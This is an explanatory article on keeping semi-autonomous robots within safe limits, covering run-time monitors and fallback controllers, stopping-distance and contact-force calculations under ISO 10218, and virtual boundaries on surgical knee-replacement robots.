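# Keeping semi-autonomous robots within safe operating limits

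## What an operating envelope is and how it is enforced

A semi-autonomous robot does part of its work by itself and leaves the rest to a person. Examples include factory arms that a worker steers by hand, surgical robots, cars that hold their lane while a driver supervises, and driverless taxis that contact a control room when they cannot get past an obstruction. These machines need motors strong enough to lift, cut or travel, and such motors can also injure people. Each machine is therefore safe only at certain speeds and forces, in certain places and under certain conditions, and its builders must provide a way to keep it within those limits.

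A machine's operating envelope is the set of states and conditions in which its designers intend it to work safely. Some of its limits are physical quantities, such as how fast an arm may move or how hard it may press against someone's hand. When a worker programs an industrial arm from within its reach, the arm may move no faster than 250 mm per second, which is slow enough for a person to get out of the way. This limit appears in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, writes for its inspectors and bases on the 2012 American edition of the industrial robot standard.

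Other limits are spatial. OSHA uses the term "maximum space" for the full volume that an arm, its tool and its load could reach. Limiting devices, which work independently of the robot's program, confine the arm to a smaller volume called the restricted space. The arm keeps moving for some distance after a device triggers, so the edge of the restricted space is where the arm comes to rest. If the factory drew the line at the trigger point, the arm could hit a person standing just outside it.

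Limits on conditions are harder to define than limits on speed and position, which sensors measure as numbers. Weather is one such condition. A driving system may be fit for a dry motorway but unfit for the same motorway in snow (for road vehicles, engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain). The type of task is another, and sensors don't give a number for whether a robot is doing the intended task. An arm that is safe when moving cardboard boxes may be unsafe when moving sheet metal at the same speed and along the same path. OSHA calls for a separate risk assessment even for two identical robots in one plant, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

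### What the person does

When a person shares the controls with a machine, both shape the motion at the same time. OSHA describes a robot arm that carries the weight of a heavy box while a worker guides it by hand onto a truck. The arm moves only while the worker presses a hold-to-run control, so letting go stops it.

A person who watches continuously leaves the motion to the machine but must be ready to step in at any moment, without a prompt. The driver of a car with automated steering has this job. It is awkward because the person may have very little time to react after long stretches with nothing to do.

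A person who answers on request may be busy elsewhere until the machine sends a question. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the chief executive of the company STATE16, describes a safety check that can authorise an action, modify it, block it, hand over to a fallback, or escalate the decision to a human in this role.

How much safety each role can supply depends largely on time, and a small calculation makes the dependence visible.

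### A cart in front of a wall

A cart is rolling towards a wall 1 m away and can brake at 2 m/s². From speed v, with deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. That distance is 1 m when v is 2 m/s, so 2 m/s is the highest speed from which the cart can stop without hitting the wall.

Suppose the cart is moving at 3 m/s at the same spot. A check that only looked for contact with the wall would find no fault. But the cart needs 2.25 m to stop and has only 1 m, so it will hit the wall at about 2.2 m/s even under full braking.

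Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on this branch of control engineering, separate the two ideas formally. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at present: for the cart, every state in which it has not hit the wall. The safe set is a smaller set, inside the constraint set, from which some available control can keep the machine within the rules indefinitely. With distance d in metres and speed v towards the wall in metres per second, the cart's safe set is the set of states where

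4d − v² ≥ 0.

At 1 m and 2 m/s the left side is exactly zero. At 1 m and 3 m/s it is −5, and the collision has become inevitable. (Control barrier functions, a tool for learned controllers, build on functions of this kind.)

The cart can remain safe indefinitely by stopping and staying stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving while in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues give a loiter circle, which the aircraft can fly repeatedly, as the equivalent.

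So far the brakes have acted instantly. Real sensors, computers and brakes take time, and the cart keeps rolling while they work. With a reaction delay τ, during which the cart holds its speed, the stopping distance becomes

vτ + v²/(2a).

A delay of 0.2 s lowers the highest safe speed 1 m from the wall from 2 m/s to about 1.64 m/s. At that speed, the cart rolls 0.33 m before the brakes engage and 0.67 m after. If the monitor triggered the brakes only when the cart reached 2 m/s, the cart would travel 0.4 m during the delay and hit the wall at nearly 1.3 m/s. A monitor therefore has to act before the machine reaches the limit, and how early depends on the speed, the brakes and the delay.

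| Distance to the wall | Highest safe speed, no delay | Highest safe speed, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.83 m/s | 2.46 m/s |
| 1 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.64 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.07 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.35 m/s |

The delay reduces the cart's permitted speed by 13 per cent at 2 m and by 45 per cent at 10 cm. Machines that work close to people operate at the shorter distances, where a slow computer reduces their permitted speed by a larger percentage.

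The same formula covers a person with a finger on the brake button. If that person takes one second to see the danger and press, the highest safe speed at 1 m falls to 0.83 m/s. The formula can't sensibly be applied to a person who answers on request, since the answer may take a minute. The cart must therefore be able to stop and wait on its own before it sends a question.

Or applies the formula to a warehouse robot and adds a fixed margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m of clear floor. If a pallet blocks the sensors' view so that they can confirm only 0.8 m, the robot should not carry out the command, even if the route looks sensible and the software that proposed it gave it a high confidence score. The floor behind the pallet may be empty, but the safety check can count only the floor that the sensors have confirmed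 is clear.

### Monitor, fallback controller and switch

Most systems that keep a robot inside its envelope follow one pattern, which Hobbs and colleagues describe in cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots. A task policy, often a learned one, selects actions to do the job. A runtime monitor checks whether the robot is inside its envelope or about to leave it. A fallback controller, simpler and better verified than the task policy, can take a safe action such as braking. A switch determines whether the task policy or the fallback controller commands the motors. Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

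Suppose the cart's monitor runs ten times a second. The cart is 1 m from the wall, moving toward it at 1.5 m/s, and the task policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The cart could still stop in 0.86 m. If the monitor allowed this command for a tenth of a second, the cart would be moving at 1.7 m/s with 0.84 m left, and would need 1.06 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to reject the command while the cart can still stop in time. The fallback controller then brakes, and the cart stops about 14 cm short of the wall.

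A hard switch of this kind can cause jerky motion. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the task policy may speed up again, so the cart repeatedly accelerates and brakes as it approaches the wall, which wears out the brakes. Designers can keep the fallback in control until the cart has stopped, a set time has passed, or a person hands control back. Alternatively, they can use a more gradual safety filter, which leaves safe actions unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible.

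Every monitor can also miss a real danger or intervene when there is none, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm because passengers can take the stairs, with systems whose needless interventions interrupt an important job. The people in charge of those systems may eventually switch the monitor off.

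Hobbs and colleagues advise against this pattern where engineers can use a simple controller or test the existing one exhaustively. A monitor and a fallback add cost and give the machine more parts that can fail and more openings for an attacker. Engineers also have to make sure the monitor itself works. They usually keep it simple enough to verify and have it test its own inputs, for instance by detecting when a sensor stops sending data or reports an impossible value.

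### Where a limit can be put

The most dependable limits are built into the robot's hardware. An arm with weak motors cannot press hard, whatever its software commands, and soft joints or padding spread the force of a blow. These limits still work when there is a programming error, a wrong map or a failed sensor. However, they also apply when nobody is near, so an arm too weak to hurt anyone is always too weak to lift an engine block. Nor do they cover what the arm is holding, which could be something as light and dangerous as a kitchen knife. OSHA warns that robots able to carry only 3 kg can still do very dangerous work.

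An independent enforcement layer, such as a monitor and fallback controller, lets designers keep the strong motors and restrain them only when necessary. Because the layer works the same way for any task policy, a company can retrain the policy every week without verifying the layer again, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. The layer can guarantee only that the machine will stay within limits that somebody has written down in measurable terms, provided that the sensors are right and the machine behaves as the designers' model predicts. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, the cart needs 1.67 m to stop from the supposedly safe 1.64 m/s, and a monitor that still calculates with dry-floor braking will not prevent a crash. Designers can allow for the worst floor they expect, but the cart will then be slower on all the others.

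Engineers can train the task policy itself to stay within the limit. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, they can penalise unsafe behaviour. This can teach a policy habits that nobody knows how to write as a formula, and the enforcement layer has to intervene less often if the policy rarely approaches its limits. But Hobbs and colleagues note that the penalties are hard to weigh against the rewards for doing the job, and that this method offers no guarantee once the machine is in operation. A policy that has behaved well in the situations it has met may not do so in a new one.

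OSHA ranks procedures, warning signs, training and protective clothing as the least effective safety measures, though it accepts that they are sometimes the right ones. Rules for the human operator fall in this group. They depend on people remembering them, and OSHA names over-familiarity as the most common problem among people who program and repair robots, who know the machine so well that they stand where they should not. Still, many limits on operating conditions can be enforced only through rules. For example, no sensor on an ordinary robot arm can detect that someone has given it a job it was never meant for.

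Real machines combine these measures, and often enforce an important limit in two or three places. This helps most when the measures fail for different reasons. For example, if a monitor and a task policy use the same camera, a fault in that camera can make both wrong at the same time.

### Safety functions and performance levels

Factory engineers describe the enforcement layer in terms of safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. For example, a circuit that measures an arm's speed and stops it above 250 mm per second performs a safety function, while the separate program that moves the arm at 200 mm per second performs an ordinary one. OSHA asks for such speed monitoring wherever safety depends on speed.

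Because people will rely on it, a safety function needs a measure of how reliably it works. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades this in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), according to how often a dangerous failure may occur. A failure is dangerous here if it leaves the hazard unguarded. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a guide from a maker of industrial controls, gives the ranges:

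| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|
| a | from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | from 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | from 1 to 3 in a million |
| d | from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

This figure is called a probability in older texts and an average frequency in the revised standard. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the change of wording makes no technical difference.

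At the weak end of level d, a machine running continuously would fail dangerously about once every 114 years. In a fleet of a thousand, there would be a dangerous failure about every six weeks. Most of these failures need not hurt anyone, because a person would also have to be in the way when the limit was needed.

A performance level grades how reliably the safety function works, not whether its limit is correct. The cart with the 0.2 s delay could still hit the wall if its speed monitor were built to level e but set to 2 m/s. Performance levels are also hard to apply to a learned task policy. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a sensor fails, but neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees about their behaviour. This is a practical reason to place the safety function outside the network.

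### Three kinds of stop

When a safety function acts, it usually stops the machine, and the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power at once. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop because the motors can no longer help slow the machine. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a halt under control, and then the power goes off. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards. Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories* adds that the company's robot arms keep to their planned path during a category 2 stop.

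An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override every other function in every mode of operation, according to the standard as reproduced in a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL. Category 2 suits frequent interruptions, such as a worker reaching in to collect a part. OSHA explains that it lets the robot resume faster and reduces wear on its switches. However, the motors stay powered while the worker's hand is nearby, so a safety function has to monitor the standstill and trigger an immediate stop if the arm moves.

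Cutting the power is the safest choice for many machines, but it can be dangerous for those that need power to brake or hold themselves up. If the cart can brake only with its own motor, a category 0 stop leaves it rolling freely towards the wall. A hydraulic arm that loses pressure can drop onto the person below, a hazard that OSHA lists, and a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright.

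## A factory robot arm working beside people

Traditional industrial robot arms work behind fences and stop when someone opens the gate. Many newer arms share a bench with workers, without a fence, so someone has to decide how fast the arm may move near a person and how hard it may hit one. The international standard ISO 10218 covers both arrangements. Its current edition appeared in February 2025 and replaced one from 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself and mainly concerns its manufacturer. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the program, and concerns the integrator, the firm that puts them together. Part 2 also applies to factories that buy an arm and set it up themselves, as Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content*, though these factories may assume it doesn't. She led the committee that wrote the new edition, and she works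 for the arm maker Universal Robots.

In the new edition, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to the US standards body ANSI. Some of the additions state what careful readers could already infer from the 2011 text. Nelson Shea gives the example of lifting, for which the old edition set no safety factor. She knows of no harm that resulted, since an arm too weak for its load would not have worked. More substantially, Part 2 now contains most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots in shared workspaces. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), a comparison of the two editions, notes that methods that were once recommended are now mandatory.

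The standard also has legal effect in the European Union, where a machine that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the safety requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list on 7 September 2026. That list lapses on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive the list is based on.

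### What makes an application collaborative

Manufacturers sell light arms with rounded joints as "collaborative robots", or cobots. ISO (2025) avoids the term because engineers can only develop and check a whole application as collaborative, and the robot is just one part of it. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an engineer from the chip maker Analog Devices who sat on the committee explains that even a large conventional arm can work in a collaborative application if a laser scanner or a depth camera detects people in time.

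An application counts as collaborative if, at some stage, the robot and a worker carry out tasks within the same safeguarded space. ISO 10218 provides three methods for this:

- In hand-guided control, the worker moves the arm directly. Where the risks call for it, the worker holds a three-position switch that enables motion only in its middle position, so the arm stops whether a startled person lets go or clenches.
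- In speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows or stops early enough to be at rest before a person can reach it.
- In power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person, but too gently to injure them.

The older rules had a fourth method, in which the robot stood still under supervision while a person was in its space. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, note that the new edition no longer treats this as a collaborative capability but still includes monitored standstill as a safety function. All three work at INAIL, the Italian institute that insures workers against accidents.

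The worker shares control of the arm only in the hand-guided method. With the other two methods, the worker may be thinking about something else, so the safety functions have to keep the arm safe without anyone's attention, even when a person turns round without looking or reaches across the bench for a screwdriver.

The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. It covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's own movement. A separate draft standard covers robots that have to balance.

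### More safety functions, and a choice about redundancy

By Nelson Shea's count, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions, and the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She expects every manufacturer to find gaps in its products. Part 2 has its own list, with a default performance level for each function. Matthias Umbreit, another member of ISO's robotics committee, gives some examples in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*:

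| Safety function | Intended result | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective devices control cease | d |
| Enabling function | A protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below the set limit, which is at most 250 mm/s | d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level in the table because it is a backup for a person to use when something else has gone wrong. A protective stop may be the only thing that prevents an arm from reaching someone who has not noticed it. A designer may depart from a default level after a fuller risk assessment, which requires more documentation.

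The committee argued for years over redundancy. The 2011 edition required level d and an architecture called category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. This usually means two channels that check each other. The new edition also accepts a design without that redundancy if it fails dangerously fewer than 4.43 times per ten million hours. At that rate, a machine that runs continuously fails dangerously about once in 258 years, less than half as often as one at the weak end of level d.

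The Analog Devices engineer defends the change by arguing that design errors are now a greater concern than random breakdowns in complex electronics. A second channel that runs the same faulty program repeats the fault. Modern chips can also test themselves more often and more thoroughly than older mechanical parts. To reach the new figure, a single channel must average 62 years between dangerous failures, and its self-tests must catch 90 per cent of them. The old rule would have accepted two channels whose tests caught only 60 per cent, though with ordinary components that arrangement could be less reliable than the single channel.

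The engineer's employer makes the kind of chips that would benefit, and the calculation depends on the accuracy of its estimates. A single channel has no backup if a fault is among the 10 per cent that the self-tests miss. Two channels of different design would protect against that fault and many programming errors, at a higher price. Before the new edition appeared, Markus Winter of the automation company KEBA wondered in its *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) whether single-channel safety systems would follow in robotics, and his colleague Christian Leng asked the same about other industries.

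### Keeping the robot at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring applies the stopping calculation for the cart in front of a wall, except that the wall is now a person walking towards the cart. The minimum distance between robot and person is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the speed of the person and v_r is the speed of the robot towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from when the person comes too close until the brakes begin to act, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop. The first term is the distance the person travels during both periods. The second is the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake, and B is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or arm can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

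Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 s, and the robot moves at 1 m/s and stops in 0.3 s. In the 0.4 s before the robot stops, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before braking and, if it slows evenly, 0.15 m while braking. With 0.20 m for C and Z together, the minimum distance is 1.09 m, and more than half of it comes from the person's walking.

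A slower robot needs less room, partly because it also stops sooner. With the same brakes, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Minimum distance to a walking person |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.12 m |

Delay adds more to the minimum distance here than it did for the cart, because the person keeps moving too. At a robot speed of 1 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m. If a camera system took 0.5 s to recognise a person, the minimum distance would rise from 1.09 m to 2.13 m, which is more floor space than many workshops have available.

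The robot will have stopped before the person arrives, but the person can still walk into it. The guarantee depends on the assumed walking speed. Someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s that the robot needs to react and stop, so the minimum distance rises to 1.65 m. An integrator who expects people to run has to enter a higher speed and accept a larger minimum distance.

In Part 2, the annex on separation distance is normative, so an installation has to follow it to meet the standard. The annex on limits for physical contact is informative, which makes its figures guidance. But the main text requires integrators to keep contact within safe limits, so an integrator who uses other figures needs good reasons for them.

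### Limiting the force of contact

A worker who fits components into a frame while the arm holds it cannot stay a metre away, so the arm has to be safe to touch while it moves. Its speed limit depends on which part of the body it could hit and whether that part can move away. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to recoil, such as a worker's upper arm. In quasi-static contact, it traps a body part against something, such as a hand against a table. Umbreit adds that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces. A force of 280 N spread over 20 cm² of padding gives a pressure of 14 N/cm², while the same force on a 0.5 cm² edge gives 560 N/cm².

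The speed limit for a free body part follows from a simple model, in which the robot is a moving mass that runs into a spring, and the spring is attached to a second mass. The spring represents soft tissue and the second mass the part of the body behind it. If m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part, the effective mass of the collision, μ, is given by

1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

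At a relative speed v, the collision can put an energy of ½μv² into the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has absorbed F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit F:

v = F/√(μk).

The figures usually quoted from ISO/TS 15066 for the chest are a transient contact limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), drawing on the final draft of the standard, reports that the basic method takes half of the robot's total mass as its effective mass. A 30 kg arm with no load therefore has an effective mass of 15 kg. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is then 10.9 kg, which limits the speed to about 0.54 m/s. At that speed, the chest absorbs about 1.6 J.

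The robot itself carries 2.2 J at that speed. The remaining 0.6 J pushes the person backwards rather than compressing the chest. Some researchers nevertheless require the robot's whole kinetic energy to stay below what the body part can absorb. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review of such limits, objects that this rule treats the person as infinitely heavy and slows robots more than necessary. For the chest, the rule lowers the permitted speed only from 0.54 to 0.46 m/s. The difference is larger for a free hand, which is much lighter. For a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and the same 280 N limit, the collision formula permits 1.35 m/s and the stricter rule permits 0.26 m/s.

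But the stricter rule describes a trapped hand well, because a hand flat on a table really cannot recoil. ISO/TS 15066 also halves the force limit for quasi-static contact. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg, the two situations compare as follows:

| Body part | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Chest, against a wall | 140 N | 0.23 m/s |
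| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand, against a table | 140 N | 0.13 m/s |

An integrator who overlooks a place where the arm can trap a hand may set the speed ten times too high. It often makes more sense to remove the trap than to slow the arm, for instance by leaving a gap wide enough for a hand between the arm's lowest position and the table.

The speed formula covers only the energy of the moving arm. Once the arm has trapped a hand, its motors can keep pressing, so the controller must also limit their force. Early designs inferred a collision from changes in motor current and then stopped the arm. This shortens the contact, but only a lower speed beforehand can weaken the initial impact.

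Halving the arm's mass is also a rough approximation, because the arm's resistance to a push depends on whether it is outstretched or folded and on the direction of the push. More exact methods calculate the mass that a person would feel at the point of contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* points out that one of these methods assumes that the person is standing still in a known posture and that the critical point of contact is known in advance. People at work meet these assumptions only some of the time. Other methods avoid them by limiting the robot's total kinetic energy, but tend towards the caution that *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* criticises.

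### The pain experiments behind the limits

The contact limits are based largely on pain experiments at the University of Mainz, whose occupational medicine institute completed its final report in December 2014. The researchers pressed a flat metal surface of 1.4 cm², with rounded edges, against volunteers and recorded the force and pressure at which each began to feel pain. The results were the basis for a table of 29 body regions in ISO/TS 15066, and that table is now in the informative annex of Part 2.

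The onset of pain is a cautious threshold, since people normally feel pain well before they are injured. Researchers can also measure it on volunteers without injuring them. A limit based on pain makes practical sense in a factory too, because workers will find ways to switch off or avoid a robot that keeps hurting them, even if it never injures them.

Applying the laboratory results to a factory is less certain. The volunteers felt steady pressure, while many real contacts are short blows. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the specification's limits for transient contact were estimated from the pressure values, using conservative assumptions. The factor of two between the limits for steady and transient contact is therefore largely a matter of judgement. A workforce also includes people with bruises, arthritis or thin skin, who may feel pain sooner. Each measurement concerned a single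 contact, whereas a badly placed robot arm could hit the same forearm fifty times in a shift.

The 2025 edition also uses the Mainz results to define a class of robots too weak to do much harm. A Class I robot has moving parts of no more than 10 kg, cannot exceed 250 mm/s, and cannot press with more than 50 N. The hardware itself must impose these limits, without relying on any safety function. A 10 kg mass moving at 250 mm/s has 0.31 J of kinetic energy, about a fifth of what the chest may absorb in the example above. A force of 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body area in the Mainz study.

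The safety functions of a Class I robot need only reach performance level b because the hardware provides most of the protection. At the lowest reliability that level allows, a machine that runs continuously fails dangerously about once in eleven years. All other industrial robots belong to Class II, which Umbreit expects to include the vast majority.

Ferraro and colleagues see two difficulties with the new class. The first is that the minimum contact area in the test for the 50 N limit is given as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm² on the smaller area and 50 N/cm² on the larger. Both pressures should be painless according to the Mainz results, but two laboratories could measure the same robot differently.

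Class I is also limited because it describes an arm without its tool. If the arm presses a blade with a 1 mm² tip against someone's skin at 50 N, the pressure is 5,000 N/cm². An integrator who adds a dangerous tool may need a protective stop at level c or d, but the arm supplies one at level b. Where the arm and the tool have to stop together as one function, the part with the lower level limits the whole function, so a level b arm and a level c tool generally reach level b. The integrator can add a separate safety function outside the arm or ask the manufacturer for better internal diagnostics, but either option loses some of the savings that made the weak arm attractive.

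### A learned policy under the same limits

Both formulas apply unchanged to a learned task policy, so an integrator can build them into the safety filter between the policy and the motors.

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff filtered a learned policy's actions to keep a robot arm separated from people. A filter of this kind calculates every position a person could reach in the next moments and every position the arm would pass through while stopping. It allows the policy's action only if the arm could stop completely before the person got within its range.

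The proof holds as long as people move no faster than the filter assumes and the sensors locate them within the stated error. A factory would have to show separately that the camera, the computer and the wiring reach performance level d, which would be much harder if the camera relied on a neural network to recognise people.

Such a filter reduces how much work the arm does, and the size of the reduction depends on the method. Suppose an arm works at 1 m/s when alone, and a worker stands near it for a fifth of the shift. If the arm stops whenever the worker is near, it does 80 per cent of the work it could do alone. If it keeps to the chest limit of 0.54 m/s all day, without tracking the worker, it does only 54 per cent. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* finds this drawback in most force-limiting methods, which assume that contact is possible at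 any moment and slow the arm even when everyone is far away.

Some researchers therefore switch between the two methods according to distance. In the example, the arm would work at full speed while alone and at 0.54 m/s near the worker, and would do 91 per cent of the work. With the brakes from the earlier example, it could also wait until a walking person is 0.79 m away before it starts slowing, compared with 1.09 m if it had to stop completely. However, the arm needs both a reliable way to locate people and a reliable limit on contact, and a fault in locating people could let it hit someone at full speed.

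This result would not hold if the worker had a hand on the table, because the arm would then have to slow to 0.13 m/s near the worker. It would do about 83 per cent of the work, only slightly more than if it stopped instead. The time a learned policy loses may therefore depend more on the layout of the bench than on the quality of the policy.

### Injuries from the pace of work

People can still be injured in a workplace where the robot stays within all these limits. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran studied injuries in Amazon's warehouses, where robots mainly carry shelves of goods to the workers who pick from them. They found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots, and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. With changes of that size, total injuries rise unless severe injuries made up at least about two-thirds of the total to begin with.

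A plausible explanation is that robots take over much of the walking and heavy moving, leaving people with faster, more repetitive work at one station. Workers can then strain their shoulders from lifting too many items an hour, even if the robot never touches anyone. Neither the separation formula nor the contact formula includes the lifting rate.

The comparison cannot prove this explanation by itself. Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses would receive robots, and those warehouses may differ from the others in size, goods or production targets. Injury counts also do not show whether a strain came from the robots' pace or from a target that a manager would have imposed anyway. Since these robots carry shelves, the percentages may not apply to an arm that shares a bench with a worker. To find out, a factory would have to record strains and working pace alongside collisions, before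 and after it installs the arm.

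## A surgical robot that stops the surgeon's tool at a boundary

In some knee replacements, a robot limits where the surgeon can cut, whereas safety functions in a factory protect people from the robot. The surgeon and the robot hold the same cutting tool. The surgeon moves it through the bone, and the robot's motors push back at the edge of the region the surgeon planned to remove. The robot acts as the safety filter, with the surgeon in place of the task policy.

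Engineers call this edge a haptic boundary, an active constraint or a virtual fixture. *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014) describes a controller that regulates motion according to its direction. The surgeon can freely slide the tool along the boundary or pull it away, and feels resistance only when pushing the tool into the boundary.

Engineers at Imperial College London brought the idea to knee surgery with Acrobot, short for "active constraint robot". The most widely used system today is Mako, made by the US company Stryker. Surgeons use robotic assistance in 6 per cent of knee replacements in the UK, 16 per cent in the US and 42 per cent in Australia, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*.

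### From the scan to the boundary

In a total knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and fits artificial surfaces. A partial replacement covers only one side of the joint. The angles of the cuts largely determine how straight the leg will be, so the surgeon plans them in advance. With Mako, software builds a three-dimensional model of the bones from a CT scan. The surgeon then positions a model of the implant on it, and the overlap is the volume of bone to remove.

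The robot must then locate the patient's bone, a step called registration. Typically, the surgeon touches a series of points on the exposed bone with a probe whose position the system can measure. The software then finds the shift and rotation that best fit the bone surface in the scan to those points, and applies both to the planned boundary.

If the leg moves afterwards, the boundary has to move with it. Acrobot avoided this problem by holding the leg still. *Active-constraint robots* (Harris, Davies and Jakopec, 2006), a patent for the system, describes a strap for the hip, a boot for the ankle and clamps for both bones at the knee. The robot's trolley was clamped to the floor and the operating table. A large positioning arm carried the small cutting robot to the knee. Staff then locked the large arm and disconnected its power, so that a fault during cutting could not swing it into the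 patient.

Mako tracks the leg instead. A camera follows markers attached to the bones, and the software moves the boundary when the bones move. *Method and apparatus for controlling a haptic device*, a patent for the Mako system, says the surgeon may feel as if the tool has run into a wall.

Tracking can fail when someone's arm blocks the camera's view. In one version of the Mako design, the cutter then switches off and the system alerts the surgeon. If the surgeon is pressing against the boundary, the resistance stays on, because otherwise the robot arm would suddenly give way and the tool would jump forward. If the surgeon is not pressing and the view stays blocked for a set time, the robot arm goes back to moving freely, with the cutter still off.

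Some handheld tools have no robotic arm to resist the surgeon's movement, so they stop or retract the cutter when it reaches the boundary. This protects the bone, but the surgeon's hand can still push the tool into a ligament. The Mako patent also says that the interruptions lengthen the operation and can leave a rough surface. The patent was written to promote a competing design, but its point about the hand follows from how these tools work.

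### How hard the wall can be

The simplest virtual wall behaves like a spring. If the tool has gone a distance x past the boundary, the motors push back with a force

F = kx,

where k is the stiffness of the wall. Suppose k is 20 N/mm and the surgeon presses with 30 N. The tool stops 1.5 mm past the boundary, where the two forces balance. Across a shin bone 70 mm wide, a cut that is 1.5 mm too deep at one edge tilts the implant by 1.2°.

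Designers can start the resistance before the boundary, as Acrobot did. If the spring begins 1.5 mm early, a surgeon who presses with 30 N will stop exactly at the planned surface. But one who presses with only 10 N will stop 1 mm short and leave bone behind.

A stiffer wall would reduce both errors, but delay limits how stiff it can be. Like the cart with slow brakes, the tool keeps moving while the computer works out its response. With a delay τ and a tool speed v into the wall, the motors respond to a depth that is out of date by vτ. The force is then

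F = k(x − vτ) = kx − kτv.

On the way in, the wall pushes too weakly. On the way out, v is negative, and the wall pushes too hard. It therefore returns more energy than it absorbed, and the tool can start to buzz against the boundary. Friction in the arm and the surgeon's grip can soak up the extra energy if its damping, b, is greater than kτ. The stiffest stable wall is therefore about b/τ. With a damping of 20 N·s/m, the limits are:

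| Delay | Stiffest stable wall | Depth reached with a 30 N push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 40 N/mm | 0.75 mm |
| 1 ms | 20 N/mm | 1.5 mm |
| 2 ms | 10 N/mm | 3 mm |
| 5 ms | 4 N/mm | 7.5 mm |

Real controllers can add damping, so these figures are only a guide. But they show why the force calculation has to use fast sensors in the arm's joints. A camera that follows the bone can be slower, because the bone moves less than the tool. If the bone drifts at 10 mm/s and the camera's measurement is 50 ms old, the boundary is 0.5 mm out of place.

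Corners cause another kind of instability. If the software pushes the tool away from the nearest surface, a small movement near a sharp edge can change which surface is nearest, so the force abruptly changes direction. Harris and colleagues propose calculating where the surgeon's push would meet the boundary and basing the resistance on that point.

If the arm's motors can supply at most 60 N, a surgeon who pushes harder than that will go through the wall. Stronger motors would prevent this, but they would also make it harder for the surgeon to hold the arm back if its software failed.

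### Accuracy in the trials

Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, tested Acrobot in a randomised trial of partial knee replacements in 27 patients. Surgeons used the robot on 13 knees and conventional surgery on 15. The main measure was the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone, seen from the front on a CT scan after the operation. This angle was within 2° of the plan in all 13 robot-assisted knees, compared with 6 of the 15 conventional ones. If the robot made no difference, a result this strongly in its favour would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

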